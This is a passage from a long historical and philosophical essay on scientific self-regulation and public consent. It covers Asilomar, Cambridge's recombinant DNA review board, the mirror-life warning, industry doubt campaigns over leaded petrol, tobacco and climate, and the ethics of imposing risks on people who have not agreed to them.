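The international meeting opened at the same conference centre on 24 February 1975. Berg drew up the final list of about 150 people, about 90 of them American and the rest from 12 other countries. Almost all were scientists, chosen for their expertise or their involvement in the research. Sixteen journalists also attended, on condition that they file no stories until the conference had ended. They could record the sessions to help them write, but could not broadcast the tapes. The public would therefore learn how the scientists had argued only after the decisions had been made.

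The organisers also excluded biological weapons and the genetic engineering of humans from the discussion, as Grace notes. Brandt (2025), in *Shifting Values and Shifting Risks*, argues that Asilomar narrowed a public debate under way since the 1960s, when some prominent biologists had themselves promoted cloning and the control of human heredity. The new debate was about laboratory safety, on which molecular biologists could more easily claim authority. The decision to leave out weapons looks worse in hindsight because, according to Cobb (2025) in *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will*, members of the Soviet delegation were involved in their country's secret biological weapons programme.

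On the third morning the participants received an open letter from Science for the People, a left-wing group of scientists that had grown out of the protests against the Vietnam War. The signers, who included molecular biologists and bacterial geneticists, wrote that such decisions "must not be made without public participation" and that they did not believe molecular biologists could regulate the research wisely on their own. They wanted the moratorium to continue until the public had ways to take part. The participants never formally discussed the letter.

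That evening a panel of lawyers told the scientists that the public, which paid for the research, would insist on a say in it. One of the lawyers, Roger Dworkin, explained how courts might hold researchers liable for accidents, and said that even the secretary of labor might gain authority over their rules. Fredrickson writes that this made the scientists more determined to unite and show that they could finish what they had begun.

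The organisers wrote a statement overnight and gave everyone a copy on the last morning, with a deadline of noon. The biologist Sydney Brenner had already urged his colleagues to use weakened bacteria and viruses that could not survive outside the laboratory, and a group of participants had stayed up late to design one. An overwhelming majority agreed that work should resume with safeguards that would be stricter for experiments that seemed more dangerous. When Berg called the final vote, Stanley Cohen, who had developed the technique with Boyer, protested that he could not support a text without seeing its wording. Only four or five people, including Cohen, Watson and the geneticist Joshua Lederberg, voted against the statement. The next day an NIH committee adopted it as interim rules for laboratories with federal funding.

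A few weeks before the conference, Cobb reports, Berg was horrified to learn that Stanford and the University of California, San Francisco had secretly sought a patent on a key technique. This did not come up, though the public might have wanted to know about it. Cobb thinks that if it had become known in time, the whole attempt at self-regulation would have looked like a way of getting rich quickly.

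### Cambridge sets up a citizens' board

Harvard University intended to build a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, for recombinant DNA experiments at P3, the third of the NIH's four levels of physical containment (Scheffler 2025, *Asilomar Goes Underground*). The law required Harvard to hold a public meeting about its plans, and on 19 February 1976 it placed a notice in the classified section of the local newspaper. The notice referred to renovating space for research on "animal cells, tumors, viruses, and plasmids" but did not mention recombinant DNA. Few people attended the meeting.

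Several Harvard biologists objected, including Ruth Hubbard and her husband George Wald, a Nobel laureate. Scientists who shared their concern invited a city councillor to observe an internal review, and on 8 June the weekly *Boston Phoenix* ran a cover story called "Biohazards at Harvard". A secretary showed it to the mayor, Alfred Vellucci. He knew little biology but had been fighting Harvard for years, and had once proposed paving over Harvard Yard to solve the city's parking problem.

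The council held hearings on 23 June, the day the NIH published its full guidelines, and on 7 July. Biologists on both sides testified and took questions from the councillors. The scientists at Asilomar had discussed what precautions each kind of experiment required, but Vellucci asked why anyone should do such experiments in one of the most densely populated cities in the country when they could use a maximum-security laboratory far from people. He also asked what would go into the sewers, recalling that as a boy he had found the Charles River full of dead fish. When he asked the dean of Harvard's School of Public Health how he would feel if the laboratory were in Brookline, where the dean lived, the dean said he "would be sympathetic with the position you've taken."

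Vellucci was a showman with a grudge, but his questions were reasonable, and they gave the city a legal basis for acting, because Massachusetts towns had long had broad powers over threats to public health. The council used these powers to halt all recombinant DNA work in Cambridge. Scheffler gives the length of the halt as three months, while Leber (2025), in *Eine Kontroverse auf Tape*, gives it as six. The council also created the Cambridge Experimentation Review Board to judge the danger to residents.

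The board's nine members included clerical workers, physicians, a former mayor, leaders of neighbourhood organisations and Sheldon Krimsky, a Tufts University academic sympathetic to Science for the People. The city chose them, rather than drawing names by lot as a modern citizens' assembly would. For five months they worked as a kind of citizens' court, cross-examining experts for and against the research. They set the standard that the research must be safe "beyond all reasonable doubt". Nobody could have met that standard literally in 1977, when the hazards were still conjectural, and the board did not hold the scientists to it.

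On 5 January 1977 the Cambridge Experimentation Review Board recommended letting the research proceed under the NIH guidelines, with additional restrictions and health monitoring for laboratory workers. It declined to rule on the wider philosophical questions about genetic engineering. But it insisted that scientists should not decide among themselves how to balance the risks and benefits. Its own members, it said, had never worried that Harvard might lose grants or talented researchers, whereas a panel of scientists might have done so out of sympathy for colleagues.

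The council turned the recommendations into law. The ordinance banned research that needed the highest level of containment, P4, and set up a city committee to oversee the universities' safety committees. Outsiders heard the reasons, challenged them and changed the rules, which made this public deliberation in the full sense, unlike the scientists' meeting at Asilomar.

David Baltimore, a virologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) who had helped to organise Asilomar, complained to his university that the city's rules forbade work that was "legal by NIH" standards. While Harvard finished its laboratory, some of its biologists had to borrow bench space at MIT or leave the state. The city's health commissioner was unmoved, and wrote that the lack of organisms safe enough to work with was a motive to create them. By the time Harvard's laboratory was ready, the NIH had relaxed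 its guidelines so far that the university never used the laboratory for P3 experiments.

Leber thinks historians have made too much of the episode. The ordinance mostly followed the national guidelines, and some reviewers at the time accused Krimsky, who wrote one of the standard histories, of bias because he had sat on the board. Many biologists had feared that citizens would not reach a moderate verdict, but the case shows that nine people with little training in molecular biology could do so after questioning specialists for months. The case is not evidence that they found a scientific error the experts had missed.

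### Why companies came to want the rules

Biologists had warned that local regulation would drive research away. Companies using recombinant DNA could choose where to locate, and in California some settled in towns they expected to be lenient. Biogen, founded by European and American scientists, considered several sites around Boston in 1980. One of its investors warned that the Cambridge committee would limit what it could do there. Biogen chose Cambridge anyway, for reasons Scheffler found in the firm's internal papers. Its American advisers wanted to be close to Harvard and MIT, and an executive noted that in Cambridge "the battle […] has been fought", while the surrounding communities were still unpredictable.

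Another company, the Genetics Institute, wanted to open a laboratory in neighbouring Somerville, which had no rules on recombinant DNA because no university there did such work. In a letter to the city, the company blamed the earlier fears on "left wing radicals" and publicity-seeking politicians. About 200 residents came to a meeting, where a local alderman reminded the scientists that scientists like them had been frightened only five years before, and asked how they thought people in Somerville felt. The company gave up on the site, met similar resistance in Boston, and moved to Cambridge in 1982.

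Biogen meanwhile helped to strengthen the Cambridge rules. The city had accidentally repealed its ordinance in 1978, and Biogen negotiated a new one that also covered manufacturing. It accepted inspections, health monitoring and fees, and agreed to sterilise its waste, since some nearby buildings drained into leaky wooden sewers more than a century old. In return, it would need approval only once. Biogen had feared that with annual reviews, a factory worth millions could lose its permit. The council passed the ordinance in April 1981 by eight votes to one, with Vellucci opposed. In June 1982 a technician poured five gallons of engineered bacteria down a sink, and the company's president had to take water samples from the sewers and answer questions from the city.

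By then many people in Cambridge, including Vellucci, wanted the jobs and taxes that biotechnology promised. Vellucci had forced Harvard to argue in public, but he was now managing a controversy himself. Before a public hearing in 1982, he told the head of the Genetics Institute in private, "I'm going to roast you [...] but don't worry I want you here."

Greater Boston now has the densest cluster of biotechnology companies in the world, and by 2024 ninety of its communities had rules on recombinant DNA. Scheffler argues that the rules helped the industry by making public opposition less of a threat to investors. Banks asked for proof of city approval before lending money for laboratories. The records support this argument, but Harvard and MIT would have attracted companies anyway, and the industry also flourished in California under looser rules. It is therefore safer to conclude only that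 strict local regulation did not prevent the boom. In the 1990s the industry's trade association promoted a model ordinance that kept the predictability of Cambridge's rules but left approval to local health boards rather than public hearings, which removed much of the public argument that had shaped the original rules.

### Three readings of Asilomar

Luis Campos, a historian at Rice University, told an anniversary meeting in 2025 that people remember Asilomar in three competing ways: as a model of responsible self-government, a needless disruption of science, or an elitist attempt to escape outside control (summarised in Clark, 2025, *A Scientific Reckoning Returns*).

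The case for self-government is that the scientists stopped promising experiments, kept to the pause, and produced rules that governments adopted. But conditions were unusually favourable. The NIH made its rules a condition of funding, so compliance did not depend on researchers' promises alone. The field was also tiny. Michael Imperiale, a microbiologist at the University of Michigan, told Michigan Public (2025) that this made it possible to keep things under control in a way. He doubts that a meeting like Asilomar could happen again, and has come to believe that researchers should not be the only ones with a say.

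Watson soon became the best-known scientist to argue that the alarm was needless. He had signed the letter of 1974, but at Asilomar he called for an end to the moratorium and heckled that nobody could even measure the risks. Later evidence supported him. In 1977, participants at a conference in Falmouth dismissed the fear that the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli* could become a dangerous gut pathogen, and the NIH substantially relaxed its rules from the end of 1978. Grace adds that DNA often moves between different organisms in nature, which scientists did not know in 1975. Fredrickson refuses to count any of this against Asilomar, because the participants had to decide before they had the answers. This is a fair defence of the pause but a weaker one of the conference, because one working group had brought calculations suggesting that the *E. coli* danger was small, and the participants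 had too little time to absorb them.

Hurlbut (2025), in *Taking responsibility*, argues against excluding the public. He accepts that self-regulation may win the public's acquiescence and protect scientists' autonomy for a time, but says that in the long run it has bred "reactive distrust". The unanswered letter from Science for the People, the restricted agenda and the secret patent all support the charge that scientists excluded the public. Cobb also thinks the scientists adopted their own rules because they feared the federal government would impose harsher ones.

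It is harder to show that exclusion caused the distrust. Fredrickson himself describes half a decade of recriminations after the conference, with town meetings, lawsuits and bills in Congress that never became law. Watson's side could reply that people were afraid because eminent scientists had told them to be, and the Somerville alderman's question fits that explanation at least as well as it fits Hurlbut's. Cambridge offers a rough comparison, since residents there had a real say in 1976 and nobody came to the 1982 hearings to oppose Biogen's expansion. But by then scientists had grown less worried and the city needed the money, so the lack of opposition can't be credited entirely to residents' earlier say.

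The anniversary meeting at Asilomar in February 2025 tried to correct the exclusions of 1975. Its 300 or so participants included social scientists, activists, artists and members of Indigenous groups, and a fifth were young researchers. They could not agree on a joint statement, so they published 27 "entreaties", each of which needed the support of only a tenth of the participants. Making Science Public's *Asilomar 1975 and 2025* (2026) contrasts this result with that of 1975, when scientists promised to restrain themselves and the NIH could turn that promise into rules. The entreaties mostly asked other people to act and did not commit their signers to anything. Wider participation did not automatically widen the agenda either. The organisers had wanted participants to discuss research that makes viruses more dangerous, the subject of a bitter dispute over two H5N1 influenza papers more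 than a decade earlier, but there was little discussion of it.

### The warning about mirror life

Many molecules in living things could exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands. Life on Earth builds its proteins almost entirely from left-handed amino acids and its DNA from right-handed sugars. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite form of each of these molecules. Nobody has made one, but some biologists hoped to. *From mRNA stabilisation to mirror life* (2026) reports that early enthusiasts expected mirror organisms to be safe because they would not interact with other life.

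In 2019 the US National Science Foundation awarded a three-million-dollar grant to design and build mirror cells, according to Asimov Press' *The Dangers of Mirrored Life*. Kate Adamala, a biochemist at the University of Minnesota, was one of the lead researchers. In a report carried by Update Gamers (2025), she said that the experts she talked to in immunology, ecology and biosafety had thought of mirror cells as science fiction. She had known that the cells might be possible, but had assumed that the immune system would somehow detect them. The immunologists told her that it probably would not, because it recognises invaders largely by the shape of their molecules.

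During 2023 and 2024, these conversations grew into a working group of 38 scientists that worked in private. Several of them had wanted to create mirror organisms until their own analysis persuaded them of the danger. Adamala and her colleagues gave up their work on mirror cells (Zimmer 2024).

The group's members could not bind anyone else, and if they had kept quiet, nobody would have known why they had stopped. On 12 December 2024 they published a warning in the journal *Science*, together with a 299-page technical report. They estimated that scientists could build mirror bacteria within 10 to 30 years, and argued that nobody should do so without strong evidence that the bacteria would be safe. *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024) has a one-sentence abstract: "Broad discussion is needed to chart a path forward." Deepa Agashe, a biologist in Bangalore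 and a co-author, told Zimmer that it was important to think the problem through together "before the beast is in our face".

The biologists had already reached their main conclusion when they invited this discussion, but they published enough of their evidence for other specialists to dispute it, and some have. *No one’s sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all* (2026) describes researchers who think it premature to call for a broad moratorium on early work that might have medical benefits. The disagreement is partly about which research to restrict. The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it* (2026), for example, supports limits on work aimed at mirror organisms but would still allow useful mirror molecules, which could make longer-lasting drugs.

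Governments responded quickly. In January 2025 Britain's chief scientific adviser chaired a meeting of experts, and that September Germany's biological safety commission endorsed the warning. Further conferences followed in Paris, Manchester and, in September 2026, Singapore. *Circularly polarized luminescence as a contingency assay for ‘mirror life’ bio-hazards* (2026) quotes a note from the British meeting: "We won't understand many risks associated with mirror life unless it comes into being". The scientists at Asilomar had the same problem, because the experiments they restricted were the ones most likely to show whether the restrictions were necessary. They chose to proceed with precautions and learn from the results. The mirror life group rejected this approach because no laboratory's containment is perfect, and an organism that natural defences could not stop might be impossible to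 contain once it escaped.

So far the discussion has mainly involved scientists and officials. Residents have had far less power than they had in Cambridge, perhaps because nobody has yet proposed a laboratory for a city to refuse.

Mint's *AI has gotten away without the self-restraints that scientists employ* (2026) reports that the pause has held and gives five reasons: researchers agreed that the harm would be uncontainable, their field was small, no commercial money had gone into building the organisms, no state was racing to make one, and the pioneers were willing to abandon their own work. The article contrasts this with artificial intelligence, where calls for a pause have failed. The reasons are plausible, but one case cannot show that all five were necessary. Two years is also a weak test of restraint, because the scientists expected the first mirror bacterium to take at least ten.

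## How have companies managed controversy over harmful products?

No company had a financial stake in mirror bacteria, which made it easier for the biologists who studied them to warn about the danger. The sellers of leaded petrol, cigarettes and oil had far more to lose from such a warning. Many of their letters and memos have since become public, so historians can compare what these companies knew with what they told the public.

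### The engineering of consent

Edward Bernays, an American who helped to found the public relations profession, set out its theory in *The Engineering of Consent* in 1947. He compared the public relations adviser to a civil engineer planning a bridge, but the adviser's job was "the task of getting people to support ideas and programs". The adviser first adds up the money, staff and time available, masters the subject and sets a goal. Next he studies what people believe, what impulses lie behind their beliefs, and whether they get their ideas from bartenders or the *New York Times*. He uses this research to choose the campaign's themes, which must appeal to both conscious and subconscious motives. He then works through people whom the public already follows, such as the heads of medical associations, unions and women's clubs, and stages events that newspapers will report as news.

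Bernays considered all this the essence of the democratic process, an exercise of the freedom to persuade. He also thought leaders often could not wait for the public to understand a question, because the average American adult had only six years of schooling. But he said advisers should educate people as far as possible and turn away clients they consider antisocial. He admitted that people who do not deserve goodwill can still win it and keep it long enough to do a lot of damage.

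A company that gives people reasons they can check must also show them the evidence against its case, and it may change its plans in response to a good objection. Bernays's engineer studies the public mainly to find out which messages will work. He may change his goal if he learns from his research that he cannot reach it, but the method gives him no way to discover that his critics are right. He could run a campaign entirely on true statements while leaving out every inconvenient one, and the main thing stopping him would be his own conscience.

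### Leaded petrol

Companies were using some of these techniques well before Bernays wrote his essay. In 1922 Thomas Midgley and his colleagues at General Motors (GM) found that tetraethyl lead stopped engines from knocking, which made more powerful cars possible. Doctors already knew that lead was poisonous. That October a chemistry professor, William Mansfield Clark, warned the US Public Health Service of "a serious menace to the public health" and predicted that lead dust would hang over busy streets. In December the Surgeon General asked whether anyone had looked into this. Midgley replied that the question had received very serious consideration but nobody had any experimental data. He was still confident that the average street would have too little lead to detect. Sales began on 1 February 1923.

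*A 'Gift of God'?* (Rosner and Markowitz, 1985) traces the controversy over leaded petrol through letters in the US National Archives. GM and its partner, the chemical company DuPont, realised that nobody would trust a study of their own, so GM paid the US Bureau of Mines to do one. The bureau agreed to give the press no progress reports, and in its own letters it replaced the word "lead" with the brand name "ethyl" in case they leaked. In June 1924 GM gained the right to comment on the bureau's manuscripts before publication, and two months later the new Ethyl Corporation, which marketed the product, gained the right to approve them. Despite the agreement on progress reports, GM's director of research told the American Medical Association in July that the study would find no danger of lead poisoning from exhaust fumes.

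In late October 1924, five workers died and 35 others fell seriously ill at a Standard Oil plant in New Jersey, where 49 people worked with the petrol additive tetraethyl lead. A company doctor told reporters that "nothing ought to be said about this matter in the public interest". The day after the fifth death, the Bureau of Mines announced that leaded petrol posed no danger to the public. New York City, Philadelphia and many other places banned it anyway.

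On 20 May 1925 the Surgeon General brought manufacturers, trade unionists and scientists together in Washington. Frank Howard, representing the Ethyl Corporation, called the lead additive in petrol an "apparent gift of God" and asked if the country should give it up because some animals had died in experiments. Yandell Henderson, a physiologist at Yale, predicted that lead poisoning would develop so gradually that nearly everyone would be using leaded petrol before the public noticed.

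Some experts who defended leaded petrol had doubts they did not share with the conference. Frederick Flinn of Columbia University, who was studying the product for the Ethyl Corporation, had written to a government scientist on 11 May that he was convinced there was some hazard, and asked that his remarks stay confidential. Three days later, Emery Hayhurst of the Ohio health department wrote that he agreed with an official who wanted to keep lead away from the general public, but feared that human progress could not go on under such restrictions. At the conference, Hayhurst argued that any poisonings should already have come to light after 27 months of sales.

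In an apparent victory for the critics, the Ethyl Corporation suspended sales and the Surgeon General appointed seven independent scientists to investigate. He wanted an answer by 1 January if possible (Howell, Chesley and colleagues, 1926, *Report of Committee of Seven Recognized Authorities*). In the seven months they had, the scientists studied 252 people, mostly drivers and garage workers in two Ohio cities, and found no good grounds for a ban as long as regulations controlled the product's use.

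The committee knew that seven months was too short to detect a slow poison. Its members warned that wider use might eventually cause chronic disease and urged Congress to pay for continued research under the Surgeon General, but that never happened. Robert Kehoe, a scientist who worked for the industry, argued that the companies should pay instead of the public. He carried out the later studies for Ethyl and reported no evidence of a hazard. By funding the research, the manufacturers regained the control over the decision that they had lost at a public conference.

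### Tobacco

In mid-December 1953 the heads of most big American cigarette companies met at the Plaza Hotel in New York. New studies had linked smoking to lung cancer, and the companies hired the public relations firm Hill & Knowlton to help them respond. Its memo of 24 December, which PBS's *A Council of War* reproduces in part, referred to "a serious problem of public relations". According to the 2024 review *Activity of the Tobacco Industry in Research and Scientific Literature*, the firm's head, John Hill, persuaded the executives that funding science would serve them better than shunning it.

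Tobacco companies set up the Tobacco Industry Research Committee. Hill & Knowlton ran it from the floor below the firm's own offices in the Empire State Building (Tobacco Tactics' *Tobacco Industry Research Committee*). The Los Angeles Times (1994) reported that the committee had a first-year budget of $1.2 million and support from 23 Hill & Knowlton employees.

On 4 January 1954 the committee introduced itself in a full-page advertisement, "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers", which ran in more than 400 newspapers with an estimated 43 million readers (*TIRC Announced*). The committee called the link between smoking and cancer a theory that had gained publicity from experiments on mice, assured smokers that cigarettes were safe, and promised to support impartial research. An honest company could have asked for more research in 1954, so the advertisement looks worst when compared with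 what the companies later learned and kept secret.

In a memo of 15 November 1961, Philip Morris's research chief, Helmut Wakeham, told colleagues that his laboratory had confirmed at least traces of 42 carcinogens in cigarette smoke. Richard Kluger, a historian of the industry, notes that Wakeham also acknowledged that the company could and should modify its product. In public, the industry's research committee kept insisting there was no proof that smoking caused disease. An executive at another company, Brown & Williamson, explained the approach in a 1969 memo quoted in *Fake News*, an online history of disinformation: "Doubt is our product". The executive added that doubt was the best way to compete with the facts in the public's mind, and a means of establishing a controversy.

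### Exxon and the climate

ExxonMobil, formed by the 1999 merger of Exxon and Mobil, answered early accusations by inviting people to read its documents and make up their own minds. Supran and Oreskes (2017) did so in *Assessing ExxonMobil's climate change communications (1977–2014)*. They compared 187 documents: 32 internal papers, 72 peer-reviewed publications, 47 other publications, and 36 "advertorials", paid advertisements in the *New York Times* that looked like opinion articles. One of them classified each document by whether it acknowledged or doubted that climate change was real and human-caused, and both classified a sample of 36 separately to check that they agreed. They treated doubt about warming itself as reasonable up to 1990, and doubt about its human cause as reasonable up to 1995, the years when the United Nations' climate panel first reached each conclusion.

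Among documents that took a position, 83 per cent of the peer-reviewed publications and 80 per cent of the internal papers acknowledged human-caused climate change. Only 12 per cent of the advertorials did, while 81 per cent expressed doubt. The figure for internal papers is the weakest because it covers just 20 documents and depends on an allowance for reasonable doubt. Without that allowance, only 17 per cent of those that took a position plainly acknowledged the problem, while 61 per cent mixed acknowledgement with doubt. Nearly all the internal papers also date from before 1990, earlier than most of the advertorials. The peer-reviewed work provides a stronger comparison, because in the late 1990s and early 2000s the company's scientists were publishing papers that contradicted its advertisements of the same years. These papers reached few people. Other writers had cited the typical one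 21 times, whereas the *Times* had millions of readers.

An Exxon study from 1979 reported that the most widely held theory predicted "dramatic environmental effects before the year 2050" if fossil fuel use continued, though it also stressed the great uncertainty in climate models. A communications plan from 1988–89 proposed to "emphasize the uncertainty" in the science. A 1995 primer that Mobil helped write for an industry group, the Global Climate Coalition, found the contrarians' arguments unconvincing. But two years later, Mobil told readers of the *Times* that "we still don't know what role man-made greenhouse gases might play".

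Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes (2023), in *Assessing ExxonMobil’s global warming projections*, then tested how much the company's scientists had known. They compared 16 temperature projections, from 12 documents dated 1977 to 2003, with the warming that followed. They counted a projection as accurate if the 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference between projected and observed warming included zero. They tested both warming over time and warming per unit of extra heat trapped, so that a good model would not fail merely because of a wrong guess about future emissions. Between 63 and 83 per cent of the projections passed.

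Vague projections pass such a test more easily, so Supran and colleagues also gave each one a skill score. A score of 100 per cent is perfect, and zero is no better than assuming that temperatures would not change. The company's projections averaged 67 to 75 per cent, about as good as those of independent scientists. The warming Exxon projected averaged 0.20°C per decade, give or take 0.04°C. Yet in 2013 its chief executive, Rex Tillerson, was still saying that the principal drivers of climate change were uncertain.

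ExxonMobil first replied that it had never suppressed climate research. Supran and Oreskes had not accused it of this, and had concluded that its scientists contributed to the field. In 2020 its vice-president for research, Vijay Swarup, published a fuller answer (Swarup 2020, *Comment on ‘Assessing ExxonMobil’s climate change communications (1977–2014)’*). His main objections, as summarised in Inside Climate News' *Exxon Turns to Academia to Try to Discredit Harvard Research*, were that Supran and Oreskes had used Mobil's pre-merger advertorials to accuse Exxon of inconsistency, and that they had relied on a tiny set of advertorials selected by the campaign group Greenpeace. Supran and Oreskes responded that they had labelled each advertorial with the company that ran it, and that only 4 per cent of Mobil's advertorials dealt with climate change.

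Swarup's point about Mobil partly weakens the argument from the percentages, since two separate companies could sincerely have held different views. But it does not explain how Mobil could dismiss the contrarians in 1995 and echo them in 1997. It also does not apply to a 2000 advertorial in which the merged company used temperature records from the Sargasso Sea to play down human influence on the climate. The scientist who produced the records called this use "very misleading".

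The critics have interests too. Inside Climate News' *Exxon Accurately Predicted Global Warming, Years Before Casting Doubt on Climate Science* reports that a Rockefeller charity helped fund Supran's work and has also given money to Inside Climate News and to groups that support lawsuits against oil companies. Oreskes had been a paid consultant to a law firm that sues Exxon. These ties are a reason to check the coding, which readers can do because the two researchers published the quotations behind it. A company spokesman pointed out that a New York judge cleared Exxon in 2019 of misleading investors about the risks it faced from climate change. That case did not settle whether Exxon had misled the public about the science.

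### How to manufacture doubt

The companies used similar methods in all three cases, and sometimes the same people. When the tobacco committee started work in 1954, it hired Robert Hockett, who had been the first scientific director of the sugar industry's research foundation (*Sugar Industry Influence on the Scientific Agenda*).

Funding research gives a company influence over what scientists study and, if the contract allows, what they publish. It also gives the company credibility. In a 1982 letter, Exxon said its research provided "the credentials required to speak with authority in this area". Much of that research was sound, but sound research can still lend authority to misleading advertisements. The historian Allan Brandt (2012), in *Inventing Conflicts of Interest*, argues that the tobacco companies went further by deliberately creating conflicts of interest in universities to produce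 a scientific controversy.

Companies then ask for more evidence. Hill & Knowlton suggested asking why lung cancer had increased most among men when smoking seemed to have increased most among women. This was a fair question, but it had an answer. Women had taken up smoking later, and lung cancer takes decades to develop. A scientist who asks such a question in good faith can say what result would settle it, but the companies could always ask another, and their products stayed on sale in the meantime. Henderson recognized this problem in 1925, when he complained that the authorities would prohibit nothing until it had killed a number of people. He wanted manufacturers to prove that a substance like tetraethyl lead was harmless before they sold it.

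A company's message is more convincing when it seems to come from someone else. While advising a labour group that opposed leaded petrol, Hayhurst was a paid consultant to the Ethyl Corporation and secretly passed the group's criticisms to the government. He also wrote an unsigned editorial in the *American Journal of Public Health* that supported claims of "complete safety". Sixty years later, British American Tobacco ghost-wrote reports that opposed advertising bans and appeared under the name of the marketing professor J. J. Boddewyn. He did not disclose his industry ties in the 1983 and 1986 reports, according to *British American Tobacco ghost-wrote reports on tobacco advertising bans*. Bernays had recommended working through respected leaders, but readers cannot allow for an expert's bias if they don't know who is paying him.

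Finally, companies try to have decisions made in private. Tobacco firms in Britain negotiated voluntary codes on marketing and pack labelling. *Why addressing conflicts of interest is essential to progress* cites a 1989 planning document showing that the companies knew these codes were ineffective. The companies promoted the codes to head off binding laws and gain access to governments. In the United States, the National Cancer Institute invited tobacco companies to join the committee that planned its research on less hazardous cigarettes. Officials had a reasonable motive, since the companies understood the product and would have to make any safer version, but the arrangement gave the industry a say in research on the harms of its own products.

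### What ended the campaigns

Independent science, helped by a change in car design, eventually led to the end of leaded petrol. In 1965 the geochemist Clair Patterson published evidence that industry had raised lead in the environment far above natural levels. Lead ruins the catalytic converters that new American cars had from the mid-1970s, so their drivers needed unleaded fuel. The United States banned leaded petrol for road vehicles in 1996, 70 years after the Surgeon General's committee asked for continued research.

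Scientific evidence did not stop the tobacco campaign. A leading medical journal had confirmed the link between smoking and lung cancer in 1950, and the Surgeon General endorsed it in 1964, but the industry's research committee continued under a new name. Whistleblowers and lawsuits eventually made its internal documents public. In 1998, 44 years after the Frank Statement, a legal settlement dissolved the committee and two related bodies, and a 2006 court ruling barred the companies from recreating them (*Seeking to be seen as legitimate members of the scientific community?*).

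Exxon's climate campaign has no clear end. Journalists published Exxon's internal papers in 2015, 26 years after its first climate advertorial. *Rhetoric and frame analysis of ExxonMobil's climate change communications* (Supran and Oreskes, 2021) found that by then the company had largely moved from disputing the science to talking about climate "risk" and consumers' "demand" for energy. In 2018, the city and county of Boulder, Colorado, sued Exxon and another oil company, Suncor, for damages and accused them of misleading the public, which both deny (Reuters' *US Supreme Court to hear Exxon and Suncor bid*, 2026).

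The US Supreme Court heard arguments in Boulder's climate deception case against oil companies on 5 October 2026, and its ruling could decide whether more than two dozen similar claims go ahead (Kusnetz 2026, *Supreme Court Weighs Landmark Climate Deception Case Against Oil Companies*). The justices are considering whether federal law bars such suits, not whether the companies deceived anyone. One justice has withdrawn, so the court could split four to four, which would let Boulder's suit proceed (CBS News, *Supreme Court wrestles with energy companies' bid to block major climate-change lawsuit*).

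Tobacco and oil companies cast doubt on harms that other scientists had already measured. Some developers of new technologies face risks that nobody has yet observed, so critics have no death rates or temperature records to check the developers' statements against, and a call for more evidence may be sincere. AI companies are even accused of exaggerating the dangers of their products. Leaded petrol in 1925 is the closest of the three cases to this situation, because doctors had counted the dead workers but nobody had measured how years of exhaust would affect children. Even so, Flinn's and Hayhurst's letters would have been important evidence for the conference, because they showed that experts who defended the product were less sure of its safety than they appeared.

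## Do people have to agree to risks that a developer imposes on them?

Drivers in 1925 could choose whether to buy leaded petrol, but people on the pavement could not choose whether to breathe the exhaust. Philosophers call this risk imposition: exposing other people to a chance of harm that they did not choose. A simple argument explains why the companies' silence about their doubts was wrong:

1. Imposing a serious risk on other people needs a justification.
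2. The ordinary justification is that they consented.
3. People can consent only to a risk they know about.
4. A developer that conceals a risk therefore has no justification for imposing it.

### How far the argument goes

The first premise is plausible, but it is hard to say which risks are serious. Suppose that an accident at the invented laboratory would kill one resident in 100. The staff put the chance of an accident at 1 in 1,000, so each resident has a 1 in 100,000 chance of dying. If a death counts as a loss of $10 million, the expected harm to each resident (the size of the harm multiplied by its probability) is $100. Few people would let a stranger take $100 from them without asking. But if the chance of dying were 1 in 10 billion, the expected harm would be a tenth of a cent, and almost everything people do imposes some risk that small on others.

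In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, Nozick (1974) asked how likely an action must be to violate someone's rights before taking that risk is itself a violation, and he could not find a principled cutoff. Believers in natural rights hold that stealing even a penny or a pin is a violation, so they have no minimum harm from which to calculate a cutoff probability. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on risk, Sven Ove Hansson proposes that everyone has a right not to be exposed to risk by others, but that other considerations often override it, though he admits that it is difficult to say when. McCarthy's *Rights, Explanation, and Risks* starts from the view that some risks require consent and others do not. The laboratory needs to justify the risk it imposes even if nobody can say exactly which risks require consent.

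Consent is the usual justification in medicine, where a single patient can veto some treatments against expert advice (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Informed Consent*). MacLean (1982), in *Risk and Consent*, thought consent was also the most promising way to justify centralised decisions that put the public at risk. He doubted that appeals to justice, rights or efficiency would settle how safe is safe enough. The American philosopher Kristin Shrader-Frechette (1998, *Risk*) observes that people choose a fatty diet more freely than they choose to live with a liquefied gas terminal. In *Risk and Rationality*, she proposed reforms that include free, informed consent to imposed risks and rights to compensation and due process.

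A developer might prefer to pay for any damage afterwards instead of asking first. Nozick gave several reasons why this is not always enough. A man who hears that someone broke an arm and collected $2,000 might think the victim lucky, but he would feel differently if a stranger told him, "I may break your arm next month, and if I do I will give you $2,000." Victims who die cannot be compensated at all. Payment that only makes up for the harm also leaves all the profit with the person who caused it, whereas people who can refuse in advance can bargain for a share.

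Nozick also considered a system that compensated victims immediately and bribed them to keep quiet, so that nobody else would be afraid. He argued that people who knew they lived under it would still be afraid, because without reports of harm they could not estimate their own risk. Soldiers exposed to radiation in American nuclear tests were in much the same position.

The third premise does not require people to know everything about a risk. A resident who agreed to "vaccine research" without hearing the figure of 1 in 1,000 has not agreed to that risk. If she heard that figure but not the engineer's estimate of 1 in 200, it is less clear whether she has agreed. A sensible test is whether the missing information might have changed her answer. She may also say she has no time for the figures and trusts the city council to decide, but then the council needs the figures. If nobody has a reliable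 estimate, the developer can tell people that.

The conclusion goes too far, because concealing a risk removes only one justification for imposing it, that people agreed, and there may be others. If a risk is tiny, or part of a fair arrangement, imposing it may be permissible even if nobody asked the people exposed to it. Concealment makes those justifications hard to check, because outsiders need the figures to tell whether the risk is tiny or the arrangement fair. Disclosing a risk does not by itself mean that people have consented to it.

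### Four kinds of consent

A volunteer who reads about the dangers of a vaccine trial and signs the form gives actual consent. So does a technician who takes a job at a laboratory knowing the risks, perhaps for higher wages, but the laboratory's neighbours have not consented.

People consent tacitly when their behaviour shows that they agree. A couple who buy a cheap house beside the laboratory, knowing it is there, might have consented in this way. But silence is weak evidence of consent unless people know there is something to object to and can refuse without undue hardship. Few people attended Harvard's public meeting in 1976, but its notice had not mentioned recombinant DNA, so the low attendance did not show that people agreed. A tenant who stays in a flat because she cannot afford to leave has not agreed to the risk either.

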